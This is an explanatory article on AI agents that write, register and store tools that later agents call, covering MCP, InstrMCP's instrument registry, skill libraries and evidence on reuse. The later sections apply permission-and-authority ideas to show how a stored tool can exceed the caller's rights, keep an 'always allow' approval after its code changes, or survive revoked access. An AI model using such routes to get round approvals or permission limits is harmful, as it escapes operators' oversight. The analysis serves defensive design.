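# Tools that AI agents write and store for later agents: what authority they carry and how to bound it

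## How a tool written by one agent becomes callable by later agents

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop with other software. The model itself produces only text, so to read a file, query a database or move a motor, it outputs a request for the surrounding program to run a function, called a tool. People wrote the tools for the first agents, and the model selected which ones to call. Some agents now also write the code for new tools, save it and add the tools to the list of available functions. A different copy of the agent can then call one of these tools weeks later, without access to the conversation that produced it.

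Saving tools for later agents is useful in work where no fixed set of tools is enough. But a saved function keeps its errors, and it runs with whatever access the new caller's machine allows. How much a later agent can do through such a tool, and how an operator can limit that, depends on where the code is stored, which agents learn that it exists, and whether anyone reviewed it first.

### The tool-calling loop

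ToolRegistry's *Architecture Overview* describes a tool call in three steps. First, the host program, such as a chat application or a coding assistant, gives the model a list of available tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which specifies the function's parameters in machine-readable form. Second, the model decides from the user's request whether a tool would help and, if so, outputs the tool's name and a value for each parameter. Third, the host program runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

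The model receives a tool's name, description and schema, while the code stays with the program that runs it. The model executes nothing itself and usually never reads the code. Nothing in the loop checks that the description matches the code, so if a tool is described as a harmless lookup but its code deletes a file, the model still decides whether to call it based on the description.

Not every tool registered with the host reaches the model. Nous Research's *tools runtime* describes how the company's Hermes Agent filters them. The host starts with the groups of tools that the operator has enabled or, if the operator has only disabled some, with all the other known groups. It then applies a further check before giving any schema to the model. Presets for different platforms let one installation offer different tools at the command line and over Telegram.

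### Listing, announcing and storing

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that standardises how a model's host program finds and calls tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client inside the host program connects to it. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the names, descriptions and schemas of its tools. When the model generates a call to one of them, the client forwards the call and the server runs the code. Clients from different companies can use the same server, so one company's agent can call a tool that another company's agent wrote.

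A server can notify clients when its tool list changes. In the Model Context Protocol's example for TypeScript developers, the server sends a notification named `notifications/tools/list_changed`, and the client fetches `tools/list` again. The notification reports only that the list has changed, so the client gets the new definition from the second fetch.

The current revision of the protocol, dated July 28, 2026, changed how clients learn about tools added at run time. According to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026), clients now get change notices only if they opt in through a long-lived stream named `subscriptions/listen`. Every response to `tools/list` must include a lifetime in milliseconds, as a hint for how long the client can reuse the list, and indicate whether shared intermediaries may cache it. The revision also removed sessions and lists that differ between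 connections. On a server that follows it, an agent therefore cannot register a tool for its own connection alone. Other clients that request the list also get the tool, unless the server distinguishes callers in some other way, such as by their credentials.

Not every client acts on the notice. In a forum post titled *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a user of Cursor's command-line agent reported that the agent ignored the notice and picked up new tools only after a restart. The user had built a small test server that started with one tool and added a second on request. A tool can therefore be on the server's list but missing from the list given to the model. This is one person's report about one product, and Cursor may have fixed the problem since.

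A server can register a tool, announce it and run it many times, then lose it when the process stops. In ipython-mcp, a server built around a live Python interpreter, the tools that an agent registers last from call to call but disappear when the server shuts down. Docker's *Dynamic MCP* gives agents a tool named `code-mode`, which creates new JavaScript tools that combine the tools of several servers. Whatever the agent adds lasts only for the current session, and the next session restores only the servers that the user has put in a saved profile. A stored tool needs a copy of its definition and code outside the session and a program that reads the copy back in.

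### One tool, two agents

*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has both. The system, InstrMCP, is an MCP server that lets an agent operate physics laboratory instruments such as magnets and amplifiers. It runs inside a Jupyter kernel, the process that executes a notebook's code and holds its variables in memory. According to the InstrMCP documentation, a proxy connects it to Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Codex. The researcher works in the same notebook as the agent. Cai and colleagues added tool creation because they think experimental protocols vary too much for any fixed library to cover.

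An agent that wants a new tool supplies a Python function, a schema in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data) and a description. Suppose that an agent has spent a session adjusting a gate, an electrode whose voltage controls the number of electrons in a sample, and that the researcher has warned it against sudden jumps. It writes a tool for gentle changes. The tool here is invented, but it has the components that InstrMCP asks for. In MCP's format, the half that models receive would look like this:

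```json
{
  "name": "ramp_gate",
  "description": "Move the gate voltage to a target in steps of at most 10 mV.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "target": {"type": "number", "description": "Final voltage in volts"}
    },
    "required": ["target"]
  }
}
```

The half that runs is ordinary Python:

```python
def ramp_gate(target):
    start = gate.voltage()
    steps = max(1, math.ceil(abs(target - start) / 0.01))
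    for i in range(1, steps + 1):
        gate.voltage(start + (target - start) * i / steps)
        time.sleep(0.05)
    return gate.voltage()
```

The function can use `gate`, `math` and `time` without defining them because InstrMCP compiles the source code at registration and binds it to the kernel's namespace, the table of names that code in the notebook can use. In that namespace, `math` and `time` are libraries that the notebook has already imported, and `gate` is a live connection to the instrument.

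The agent submits all this through an ordinary call to `dynamic_register_tool`, one of six tools that the InstrMCP README lists for managing tools. The other five update, revoke, list and inspect tools and report statistics on the registry, which stores the definitions. The server saves the definition in `.instrmcp/registry` in the user's home directory and logs the operation. No restart is needed. The agent calls `ramp_gate` with a target of 0.5, and the voltage climbs from zero in fifty steps.

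When the researcher closes the notebook in the evening, the kernel stops and the function, the variables and the connection to the instrument disappear from memory, but the file on disk remains. The next morning the researcher starts a new kernel and a new server, which reads the registry, recompiles the saved source code and binds it to the new namespace. A second agent connects, perhaps Codex if the first was Claude Code. Its client requests `tools/list`, and the response lists `ramp_gate` among the built-in tools. When the researcher asks for a gate voltage of −0.3, the tool's description matches the request, so the second agent's model outputs the tool's name and the target voltage. The client forwards the call, and the server runs the first agent's code on the instrument.

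The second agent had no part in writing that code. Its context does not include the researcher's warning about sudden jumps, and it includes the function only if the agent looks the tool up.

InstrMCP saves the text of the tool but not the state of the notebook around it. `ramp_gate` works on the second day only if the new notebook also has an object named `gate`. If somebody has since given that name to a different electrode, the tool will ramp that one. The registry is stored in a folder in the home directory, which belongs to the user's account rather than to a particular experiment, so tools from one project will presumably appear in the next.

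### Consent, scanning and the missing dialog

Cai and colleagues built three levels of privilege into InstrMCP. In safe mode, an agent has read-only access to instruments, databases and the notebook. Unsafe mode adds tools that change and execute notebook cells, which is how an agent sets instrument parameters, and the researcher must approve each of these calls in a dialog before it runs. Dangerous mode approves everything automatically. Cai and colleagues intend it for simulations and for experiments whose safe operating range is well known.

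A code scanner runs at every one of these levels. One part looks for notebook commands that reach the operating system's shell. Another parses the Python code and looks for dangerous patterns, such as executing arbitrary strings as code or starting other processes. Tools that agents create go through the same scanner and fall under the same consent rules as built-in ones. Cai and colleagues write that nobody has tested the scanner against an adversary and that a determined caller could get around it. They rely on the operating system and containers for firmer isolation.

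`ramp_gate` would pass the scan, as it should, but so would a version with a step of one volt instead of ten millivolts. The scanner checks for code that breaks out of the notebook, but in a laboratory a wrong number can be enough to damage a sample. Catching that error requires either a limit in the instrument's driver or a person to read the function.

InstrMCP's README and source code differ on whether a person gets to read a tool's code before approving it. According to the README, agents can create tools in unsafe mode, and the user must approve every registration and update in a dialog that displays the full source code. In the source code published with that documentation, the server offers the tools for creating tools only when it is in dangerous mode and the user has also switched on the `dynamictool` option. Dangerous mode bypasses consent, so in that version the approval dialog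 should never appear, and the second agent's call in the example would also go through without one.

The code is stricter than the README in one respect, because the researcher must deliberately turn the feature on. Nothing else in the main server file loads the registry, so a server that restarts in safe mode presumably offers no stored tools. However, the researcher approves the whole feature once, before any tool exists, instead of approving each function. A later release may have made the code and README match, but a laboratory that had read only the README would expect to see each function before it entered the registry.

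The README also describes capability labels, such as `cap:qcodes.read`, which the authoring agent attaches to its tool. They look like permissions, but the README calls them "NOT enforced security boundaries" and lists enforcement as planned for version 3. If an agent labeled `ramp_gate` as read-only, the tool would still set voltages.

Cai and colleagues turned off tool accumulation for their own experiments. They ran each of ten configurations of commercial agents five times on each of 37 tasks with simulated instruments, for 1,850 runs in all. The runs used dangerous mode so that no one had to be present to click. Every run began with a fresh server and kernel, and the registry was empty before each task so that tools could not carry over from one task to another. This is sound practice for a benchmark, but it means the results don't cover the case the registry exists for, in which tools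 accumulate over months and agents inherit them.

### Other ways to keep what an agent writes

Much of the research literature speaks of skills where InstrMCP has tools. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, surveyed 124 papers, 103 of them from 2026, and found the word in use for six different things. A skill can be:

- executable code;
- a lesson in ordinary language;
- a package built around a file named SKILL.md;
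- an adapter, meaning a small set of extra weights for the model;
- a record of past actions;
- a mere label for what an agent is good at.

Li treats the first four as the real subject and the last two as boundary cases. In Li's account, a changing library alters "the store that future agents will read from", and InstrMCP's registry shares this property with the rest.

Libraries of executable code are the closest parallel to these tools. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and LATM, a method in which a model makes tools for itself or another model, established the approach in 2023. The library stores each function's source code, usually with an embedding of its description, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a new task comes in, the program computes the task's embedding and fetches the functions with the nearest embeddings. A function therefore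 becomes callable only after it passes whatever check the library applies and a search retrieves it, so an agent that works on unrelated tasks may never learn that it exists. In principle, any agent that loads the library can use the function, though Li notes that code carries over only to models that can call the same runtime.

*SEARL* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training small language models by reinforcement learning. The model being trained splits a task into subtasks, and a separate model looks for a tool that fits each one by comparing each step of the plan with the tools' descriptions. The model being trained can also call a special tool that creates tools. If that call succeeds, the new tool enters a pool of candidates. At the end of each training round, the system adds up the rewards from all attempts and registers only the tools associated with the highest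 totals. These tools join the lasting store, where the model being trained can use them from the next round on.

The registration step that Feng and colleagues describe includes no human reviewer. Approval depends on the reward, which gives a point for a correct final answer and bonuses for a plan that the system can parse, a new tool in the required format and calls that return valid output. It includes no penalty for anything else a tool does on the way to the answer. The setting is low-risk, though, because the tasks are mathematics and factual questions, with a Python interpreter and a local copy of Wikipedia.

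SEARL also merges near-duplicates. It computes the similarity between a new tool *v* and each existing tool *v′* as the product of their normalised embeddings,

sim(*v*, *v′*) = **e**(*v*)ᵀ **e**(*v′*),

which lies between −1 and 1, and it merges the two when the value reaches a fixed threshold δ. In their account of the training algorithm, Feng and colleagues base the comparison on the tools' names and descriptions. Two functions with nearly the same description and quite different code would therefore count as one tool.

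A SKILL.md package is simpler than either. It is a folder containing a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts or other resources. The file opens with a name and a short description, which the host program shows to the model at the start. The model reads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them. Saving the file also registers the skill, so an agent that can write to the folder where its host looks for skills needs no special tool or server to add one. From the next session, every agent whose host reads that folder will be offered the skill. Approval depends on whether the host asks before it writes files, and on whether the person who clicks yes realises that this file will instruct later agents.

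The research systems that generate such packages check them in different ways. In Li's comparison, MetaClaw and Memento require any code that comes with the instructions to pass a check. Trace2Skill and Autorefine have a judge score the package against a rubric. MUSE-Autoskill uses unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected result.

Skills travel furthest from their author in libraries that many users share. Li describes SkillClaw, which uses different users' interactions with OpenClaw, a personal agent, to revise a common set of skills between rounds of deployment. One user's session may produce a skill that a stranger's agent later follows. Li reports that a related design, SkillsVote, uses an "evidence gate" to decide which skills to admit. Beyond that, Li's framework relies on provenance (the record of where a skill came from)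 and rollback to control sharing, and both help most after something has gone wrong.

Li's table covers 35 representative methods and lists the kind of check that each one allows. The checks include unit tests, trial runs, rewards, rubric judges and inspection by another agent. Two methods have no check, and none lists a person's approval. People may still have reviewed the tools, since many of these methods are laboratory prototypes whose makers presumably watched them closely, but the designs don't require it. InstrMCP's README describes a dialog for every new function, which is stricter than the norm in the literature, even if the published code does not deliver it.

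### Memory, throwaway code and installed tools

An agent's memory also outlasts the session and is easy to confuse with stored tools. Li's survey distinguishes them by whether they have an interface an agent can invoke, so it generally leaves out records of past episodes that lack one. A saved note that reads "ramp the gate slowly" is memory, because a later agent must still work out the steps and carry them out with the tools it already has. `ramp_gate` is a stored tool because the server runs it on request. A SKILL.md folder that contains only instructions is closer to the note, and one that contains scripts is closer to the tool. Some systems keep both together, as MUSE-Autoskill does with a separate memory for each skill.

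Agents write far more code than they keep. A coding agent that needs to convert a hundred files writes a script, runs it and doesn't use it again, and most code that agents write in a laboratory notebook is treated the same way. Such code can do as much damage while it runs as a stored tool can, but the agent that wrote it runs it itself, in the session where the user made the request, and no later agent finds it in a list of tools. The tools created with Docker's `code-mode` also count as throwaway code because they last only until the session ends, even though they are properly registered.

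Tools that a person installs last as long as tools that an agent stores and can be just as faulty or hostile, but a person chose them. Docker's design follows this distinction by keeping tools that the user adds to a profile but not tools that the agent adds. InstrMCP lets both persist and lists them together. The calling model receives each listed tool's name, description and schema, and it can't tell from these whether a physicist or another agent wrote the code unless the server includes the author in the description.

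## What agents gain by keeping the tools they write

Agents discard most of the code they write and still finish their tasks, so an operator needs a reason to let them keep any of it. The usual argument for keeping tools has four premises: tasks recur, writing a tool takes more work than calling it, a tested tool is more reliable than a fresh attempt, and a weaker model can use what a stronger one wrote. The experiments that introduced the idea in 2023, Voyager and LATM, mostly provide evidence about the last two premises, while whether the first two hold depends on the agent's tasks.

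### Two experiments from 2023

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a program for each task in Minecraft and revise it for up to four rounds. Once a second instance of GPT-4 judged the task complete, Voyager added the program to its library.

To find out what the library contributed, Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had not seen, such as making a compass. They ran each task three times with the library and three times without. The agent succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and 11 of 12 without it. With the library, it needed between 6 and 17 fewer rounds of prompting on average, depending on the task. The library therefore mainly saved time, and with three runs per task the smaller differences could be due to chance.

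Voyager's library also helped AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that had not built it. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in 4 of 12 with the library.

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), Cai, Wang and colleagues tested their method, LATM, by showing GPT-4 three solved examples of a task and asking for a Python function that would solve them. GPT-4 then tested the function on three more examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than a fifteenth as much per request, received the function with examples of how to turn a question into a function call.

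With these tools, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 18.9% to 100% at scheduling meetings and from 66.4% to 79.7% at working out the order of five objects from clues. When GPT-3.5 Turbo tried to write the tools itself, it failed in all five attempts at each, while GPT-4 succeeded in three of five.

GPT-4 also did better with its own tools than when it answered in words on four of the six tasks. Without the tools, it reasoned step by step on two of those four tasks and answered directly, from a few examples, on the other two. The comparison shows that code beats prose on problems with an exact algorithm, but it gives little support to the premise about reliability, because a model that wrote new code for every question might have done just as well. The testing was also light, and GPT-4 used the error messages to correct a mistake only twice in 60 trials.

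Later evidence on weaker models is mixed. Li's survey found several studies in which weaker models gained relatively more from stored skills, but Li does not treat this as an established effect because the studies differ too much in design. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and host program on 87 tasks, with and without human-curated skills. MiniMax M2.7 solved 34.9% of the tasks with skills, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 solved without them. But the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least, at 4.1 percentage points. A model has to be good enough to recognise when a tool applies and to fill in its parameters. In the LATM experiment, the smallest model that Cai, Wang and colleagues tried scored 0% on scheduling with the same tool that raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score to 100%.

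### When a stored tool repays its cost

Cai, Wang and colleagues drew every question in their experiment from a few known types, so the same types recurred by design. They noted that researchers had no good dataset of requests that people repeat in practice, such as booking flights by email.

Some indirect evidence comes from software repair. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) let an agent write its own scripts while it fixed reported faults in public code repositories. Across different problems, the agent repeatedly wrote variations of the same tools for editing, viewing and searching files. Other tools suited a single project. Those written for Openlibrary, which catalogues books and stores its records in a specialised format, formed a distinct cluster, so specialised operations also recur within a project.

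How often a task must recur depends on what the tool costs and what each call saves. Let *W* be the cost of writing and testing a version fit to keep, *R* the cost of having a person review it, *F* the cost of writing a throwaway version each time, and *c* the cost of finding and calling the stored one. Storage has repaid its cost after

*n* = (*W* + *R*) / (*F* − *c*)

calls. Suppose that an agent turns instrument logs into a report. The figures here are invented. A throwaway script costs $0.40 in model use, and a call to a stored tool costs $0.05, so each call saves $0.35. Writing and testing the stored version costs $1.50, and ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs $10.

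| Situation | One-off cost | Saving per call | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $1.50 | $0.35 | 5 |
| Ten-minute review | $11.50 | $0.35 | 33 |
| Review, and the tool fails less often | $11.50 | $0.75 | 16 |
| Review, and few tasks need the tool | $11.50 | $0.15 | 77 |

The third row assumes that a failure costs $5 to fix and that the stored tool fails in 2% of calls, against 10% for fresh scripts. That adds $0.40 to the saving. In the last row, reliability is equal again, but only one task in a hundred needs the tool. The tool's description adds $0.002 to the cost of every task, or $0.20 per use.

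Review accounts for most of the cost in this example. Skipping it would lower the threshold to five calls, but a faulty tool would then repeat its fault at every call. When failures are expensive, reliability matters more than the price of model use. Preventing a single voltage jump with `ramp_gate`, the tool from the laboratory example, might be worth more than all the model time the tool ever saves.

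### Gains from tools that nobody keeps

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after every task, so none of its gains came from reusing tools from earlier tasks. Xia and colleagues mention saving tools for later tasks only as future work.

Researchers changed only the prompts of mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent that works through a command line. The new prompts encouraged the agent to write scripts as tools, and they added a reminder after each step to consider whether another tool would help. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the share solved rose by 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points across the four models tested. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it rose from 70.6% to 75.4%.

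A smaller test on 50 problems suggests that the tools don't explain the whole gain. The agent solved 62% without tool creation, 64% with the initial instructions alone and 76% with the reminders as well. The reminders raised the average number of tools per problem only from 2.92 to 3.28, so some of the improvement may come from making the model stop and think.

Writing tools from scratch also cost little. The average cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and fell by a cent with GPT-5. These figures already include savings from any steps a new tool saves within the same task, but they suggest that storing tools would save little money.

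Live-SWE-agent also did slightly better than an agent with a fixed set of tools. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems, it solved 45.8% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. SWE-agent, which has editing and viewing tools that people designed, solved 43.6% with the same model. The gap is small and the two agents differ in other ways, but there is no sign here that ready-made tools beat ones written for the problem at hand. Li's survey describes another method, SkillTTA, that writes temporary skills for each task and improves results on several benchmarks without a lasting library.

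Weaker models are the exception. GPT-5-Nano's success rate fell from 44% to 14% when it had to write its own tools, because it often misunderstood the purpose of writing them and got stuck in a loop. Tools from a stronger model might have helped it, as they helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Xia and colleagues didn't test this.

### Skills written by models and by people

Stored tools save work only if they are good, and the evidence on quality is less favourable to tools written by agents. In the main SkillsBench experiment, skills curated by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Li, Liu and colleagues then had models write the skills in three of the combinations. One agent read each task and wrote a skill for it, but was told not to solve the task itself. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only that skill.

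| Host and model | No skills | Skills by the model | Skills by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with the skills that models wrote than with none. Li, Liu and colleagues examined a few runs closely to find out why. With Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of 12 runs contained no mention of the new skills. With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up the time for the task. Other skills were bad. One for measuring vital signs by radar left out a cross-check that the human-written version included, and its limits were too loose to reject an implausible reading. These findings don't fully explain the worse results, because a skill that no agent opens should not change the score.

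This experiment also differs from how agents store tools in practice. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the models wrote their skills after seeing the task and used them immediately, so SkillsBench doesn't test a library built up for unknown future tasks. The ban on solving the task matters even more, because it meant the skills were untested advice, whereas Voyager stored programs that had already worked. The size of the deficit also depends on the set-up. *SoK* (2026) cites an earlier round of SkillsBench, with seven combinations, in which skills written by models lowered the average by only 1.3 points.

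Skills that a model writes for itself seem to help only after repeated revision. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that optimises skills automatically over many rounds and reports a 60.7% success rate on SkillsBench tasks. In the same comparison, agents with human-written skills reached 56.4%, agents without skills 45.5%, and agents with skills that the model wrote for itself 42.9%. A model can therefore write skills as useful as a person's, but only with the extra rounds, which raise *W* in the break-even calculation.

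### What happens as a library grows

Each stored tool is also one more option later agents may choose by mistake. The clearest measurements in Li's survey come from a study that varied only the number of skills. The model picked the right skill 96–98% of the time from a library of 16 or 32, 92% of the time from 64, 78% from 128 and 64% from 256. LATM's dispatcher, the model that matched questions to tools, was right about 95% of the time, but it only had to distinguish six kinds of task.

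Sorting skills into a hierarchy, or searching their full text instead of only their descriptions, lets a library grow larger before accuracy falls. Li found no study that prevented this drop altogether.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance on SkillsBench tasks fell substantially when agents had to decide for themselves which skills to load, and fell again when similar but irrelevant skills were included with the right ones, even though the right skills were always available. Li, Liu and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that agents usually have no trouble finding skills. The two findings are compatible because SkillsBench supplies each task with a small bundle of skills chosen for it, while a registry that has grown for a year may offer hundreds of tools written for other purposes.

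The number of times agents call a tool is a poor guide to whether it is worth keeping. They may call it often just because its description matches many requests. On SkillFlow-Bench, a benchmark Li describes, some agents used their stored skills often and gained little. In another study that Li cites, public skills for software work improved results by an average of only 1.2%, and many made no difference or did harm. Even the curated skills in SkillsBench lowered the success rate on 13 of 87 tasks. Some of them had the agent follow a heavy procedure where a simple one would have worked.

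To find out whether a tool helps, an operator has to run the same tasks with and without it, then remove it if it doesn't help. Autorefine, a system that stores skills for agents, regularly prunes and merges them. Li reports that with this maintenance switched off, the library grew to about four and a half times its size on a travel-planning benchmark, the share of skills in use fell from 71% to 8%, and the success rate dropped from 35.6% to 31.1%. Stored tools therefore need continuing maintenance, which the break-even formula leaves out.

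### Where storage is worth it

Storing a tool makes sense when agents repeat the same operation dozens of times on the same kind of input and somebody can test the result. Examples are a laboratory that sweeps the same instrument every day and a company that extracts figures from one type of filing every week. The case for storing a tool is stronger if mistakes have serious consequences, or if a cheap model will call it and could not have written it. A small, pruned library for one project will probably work better than a large shared one, because agents have fewer tools to confuse and are more likely to need the specialised ones again.

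Keeping a tool has no advantage for one-off conversions, for investigating a single fault or for any script that a capable model can write correctly in a minute. General tools for searching and editing files are an intermediate case. Agents rewrite them constantly, which suggests that stored copies would be useful, but Live-SWE-agent's costs show that rewriting is cheap, and a version made for the problem may fit better. Agents also gain less from old tools as models improve and write correct code more cheaply. Voyager remains the most direct comparison of one agent with and without its stored code, but it took place in Minecraft with a model from 2023. A similar trial over months of ordinary work, with review and maintenance included in the cost, would provide much better evidence on whether a business or laboratory should let its agents keep their tools.

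## What authority a stored tool carries

An operator who lets agents store tools needs to know what those tools allow later agents to do. A list of each agent's access rights isn't enough, because an agent with read-only access to a laboratory's measurements can still change them by calling a tool that edits them.

### Permission and authority

Computer security calls this the difference between permission and authority. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, defines permission as a direct right to use something, such as a file. Authority is the ability to cause an effect, directly or through other programs. In Miller's example, a program named Alice may write to `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists the user accounts on a Unix computer, and a program named Bob may not. But Bob may send messages to Alice, and Alice writes whatever text Bob sends into the file, so Bob has the authority to write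 there without the permission. Authority therefore depends on who holds which permissions and on how every program along the way behaves.

The calling agent corresponds to Bob and the stored tool to Alice. When the second agent in the laboratory example calls `ramp_gate`, it needs permission to call the tool but not to set a voltage.

Authority is harder to measure than permission. An operator can read current permissions off a list, but Miller considers an analysis that stops there unsafe because it misses indirect access. Authority depends on what programs will do, so nobody can calculate it exactly in general. Miller instead calculates an upper bound on the effects an agent can cause. The loosest useful bound assumes that every program does everything its permissions allow. Calculating it requires no knowledge of the code, but relying on it means rejecting many harmless arrangements. A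 tighter bound uses facts about how some of the programs behave, which somebody has to establish first.

The two bounds are far apart for `ramp_gate`. InstrMCP binds a tool to the notebook's whole namespace, so on the loose bound a caller might do anything that code in the notebook can do, to any connected instrument. The tool's source code only lets the caller move one gate, at no more than 0.2 volts per second, but it sets no limit on the final voltage. A caller could still ramp the gate slowly to a value that destroys the sample.

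Miller gave these definitions informally. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, proposed formal versions for a small object-oriented language.

In Miller's object-capability model, a tool's permissions come from the references it holds, because a program can use something only if it has a reference to it. The program may have had the reference from the start, created the thing itself, received the reference from its own creator, or received it later from another program that already had it. All access therefore derives from earlier access. Text is only data in this model and conveys no access.

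The file that InstrMCP saves in the home directory is text of this kind and can't change a voltage by itself. The server gives the code access by compiling it and binding it to the notebook's live connections. It grants that access again each time it loads the registry, whether or not anyone still wants the tool to have it.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls authority ambient when a program exercises it without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, in which a door opens for anyone entitled to enter. Unix controls access to files this way. A program presents no credential when it tries to open a file, and the attempt succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under.

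Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, illustrate the consequences with two commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two names and must open the files itself. Because the user could have named any of their files, `cp` has to run with all of the user's access. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat`. On an ordinary system, `cat` also runs with all of the user's access, but it needs only those two open files to do this job.

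Calls to agent tools usually work like calls to `cp`. The model outputs names and values as text, and the tool's code resolves them to files, accounts or instruments, using whatever access its process has.

A program with ambient authority can use it for someone who shouldn't have it. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its home directory, so Hardy and his colleagues had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the bills, even though the user had no right to write to that file.

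Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it ran with authority from both the user and the company and could not indicate which authority it was using for each file. He argues that the compiler can't solve this by refusing every file in its home directory, because some users may have legitimate access to files there. Refusing only the billing file by name isn't enough either, because the directory holds other sensitive files and may gain more.

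Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers that the user give the compiler access to the output file itself, as the command line does for `cat`.

Hardy insists that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became unsafe when the company gave it a new permission. The same can happen to a stored tool that saves a report under any name the caller supplies. The tool is harmless on a server with access to a single folder. If the operator later gives that server access to the payroll folder, callers can overwrite the payroll file by supplying its name, even though nobody has changed the tool's code or description.

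### The case that storage adds no authority

Someone who runs coding agents may think that stored tools add nothing to what those agents can do. An agent with a command line can write any program and run it immediately, and a stored tool is just a program that an agent has saved. Deleting the tool would slow down a later agent with the same command line but wouldn't limit it, because it could write the same program itself. Miller's rule that all access derives from earlier access seems to support this, since saving text creates no new access. On this view, an operator should control where agents run code and not worry about the registry.

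The argument is right about some systems, but it assumes that the calling agent can run code, that the tool has no access of its own, that people approve tool calls the same way they approve other code, and that the permissions behind the tool still apply to the calling agent.

Some agents cannot run code of their own. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (Peilivanidis, 2026) describes Skillware, a framework in which a model can only choose a function that people have written and reviewed, and fill in its parameters. If the operator let one agent add functions to the library, every other agent could perform operations it otherwise could not. InstrMCP's safe mode limits agents to reading, but a stored tool that sets voltages would defeat that limit if the server offered it in that mode.

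Tools also often have access that the caller lacks. An agent on a laptop may be allowed to run any Python code, but its programs can't move the magnet if the laptop has no connection to it. `ramp_gate` works because it runs inside the notebook kernel, which is connected to the magnet. Similarly, a tool might send requests to a payment service using a password stored on the tool's server. The caller never sees the password, but it can trigger any payment that the tool's code allows.

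A stored tool can keep a user's approval after its code changes. Suppose a host program asks the user before it runs any new script but offers an "always allow" option for named tools. The user chooses it for `tidy_logs` after watching the tool compress some old log files. Later, an agent updates the tool to delete the files instead. The next call runs the new code without asking, although the same code in a throwaway script would have required approval. Because the approval is tied to the tool's name, anyone who can change the code behind that name can now run code without asking the user.

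Zhang (2026) argues in *Agent libOS* that a confirmation dialog in the wrapper around a tool is not enough, because the check has to happen at the operation that touches the file or other resource.

Finally, a tool can outlast the permission under which an agent wrote it. A researcher might let an agent control a magnet for an afternoon, and the agent might write and store a tool for doing so. That evening, the researcher withdraws the agent's access. If the server has its own connection to the magnet and nobody has set the tool's access to expire, the agent can still control the magnet the next day by calling the tool, although a new script with the same code would fail.

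### When the argument holds

The argument does hold when the calling agent runs the tool in the same place as its own code, under the same account, with the same permissions and approvals, and the tool adds no access. In a typical case, a coding agent saves a search script in a repository, and an agent in the same user's next session runs it through the same command line. Banning storage of the script would not limit what the second agent can do.

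Even then, the argument concerns only what the caller can do in principle. A weak model may have permission to run a program it could never write. In the LATM experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo could use GPT-4's scheduling function but could not write its own. It could call a harmful stored program just as easily.

Designers can also build a system so that the argument holds. Zhang's Agent libOS lets agents write and register tools but checks the operations those tools request against the permissions of the agent process running them. A new tool lets an agent request more things but doesn't change the agent's rights over existing files and services. Over 33 test tasks, Zhang counted no unauthorised effects out of 119 and no wrongful refusals. These are the designer's own tests, and Zhang doesn't claim that the system isolates code as firmly as an operating system's kernel.

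*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a similar precaution for tools that agents discover while running. A privileged part of the system would assign each tool a defined scope before any agent could use it. The paper presents a reference architecture and includes no measurements of a working system.

### Whose permissions a tool should run with

When a tool's author and its caller have different permissions, the operator needs a rule for which permissions apply while the tool runs. Databases have such rules for stored procedures, which are a close precedent for stored tools because one user saves the code in the database and other users call it.

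Under definer's rights, a procedure runs with the permissions of its owner, normally its author, and the caller needs only permission to run it. Under invoker's rights, it runs with the caller's permissions. According to Oracle's *Using Invoker's Rights and Autonomous Transactions* (2016), a set of course slides, the caller then needs permission to run the procedure and permission for the objects it uses, while the author needs none. The database CockroachDB offers the same choice under the names `SECURITY DEFINER` and `SECURITY INVOKER`.

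The Oracle database defaults to definer's rights, according to Oracle's *Managing Security for Definer's Rights and Invoker's Rights*, while the PostgreSQL database defaults to invoker's rights, according to CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL*.

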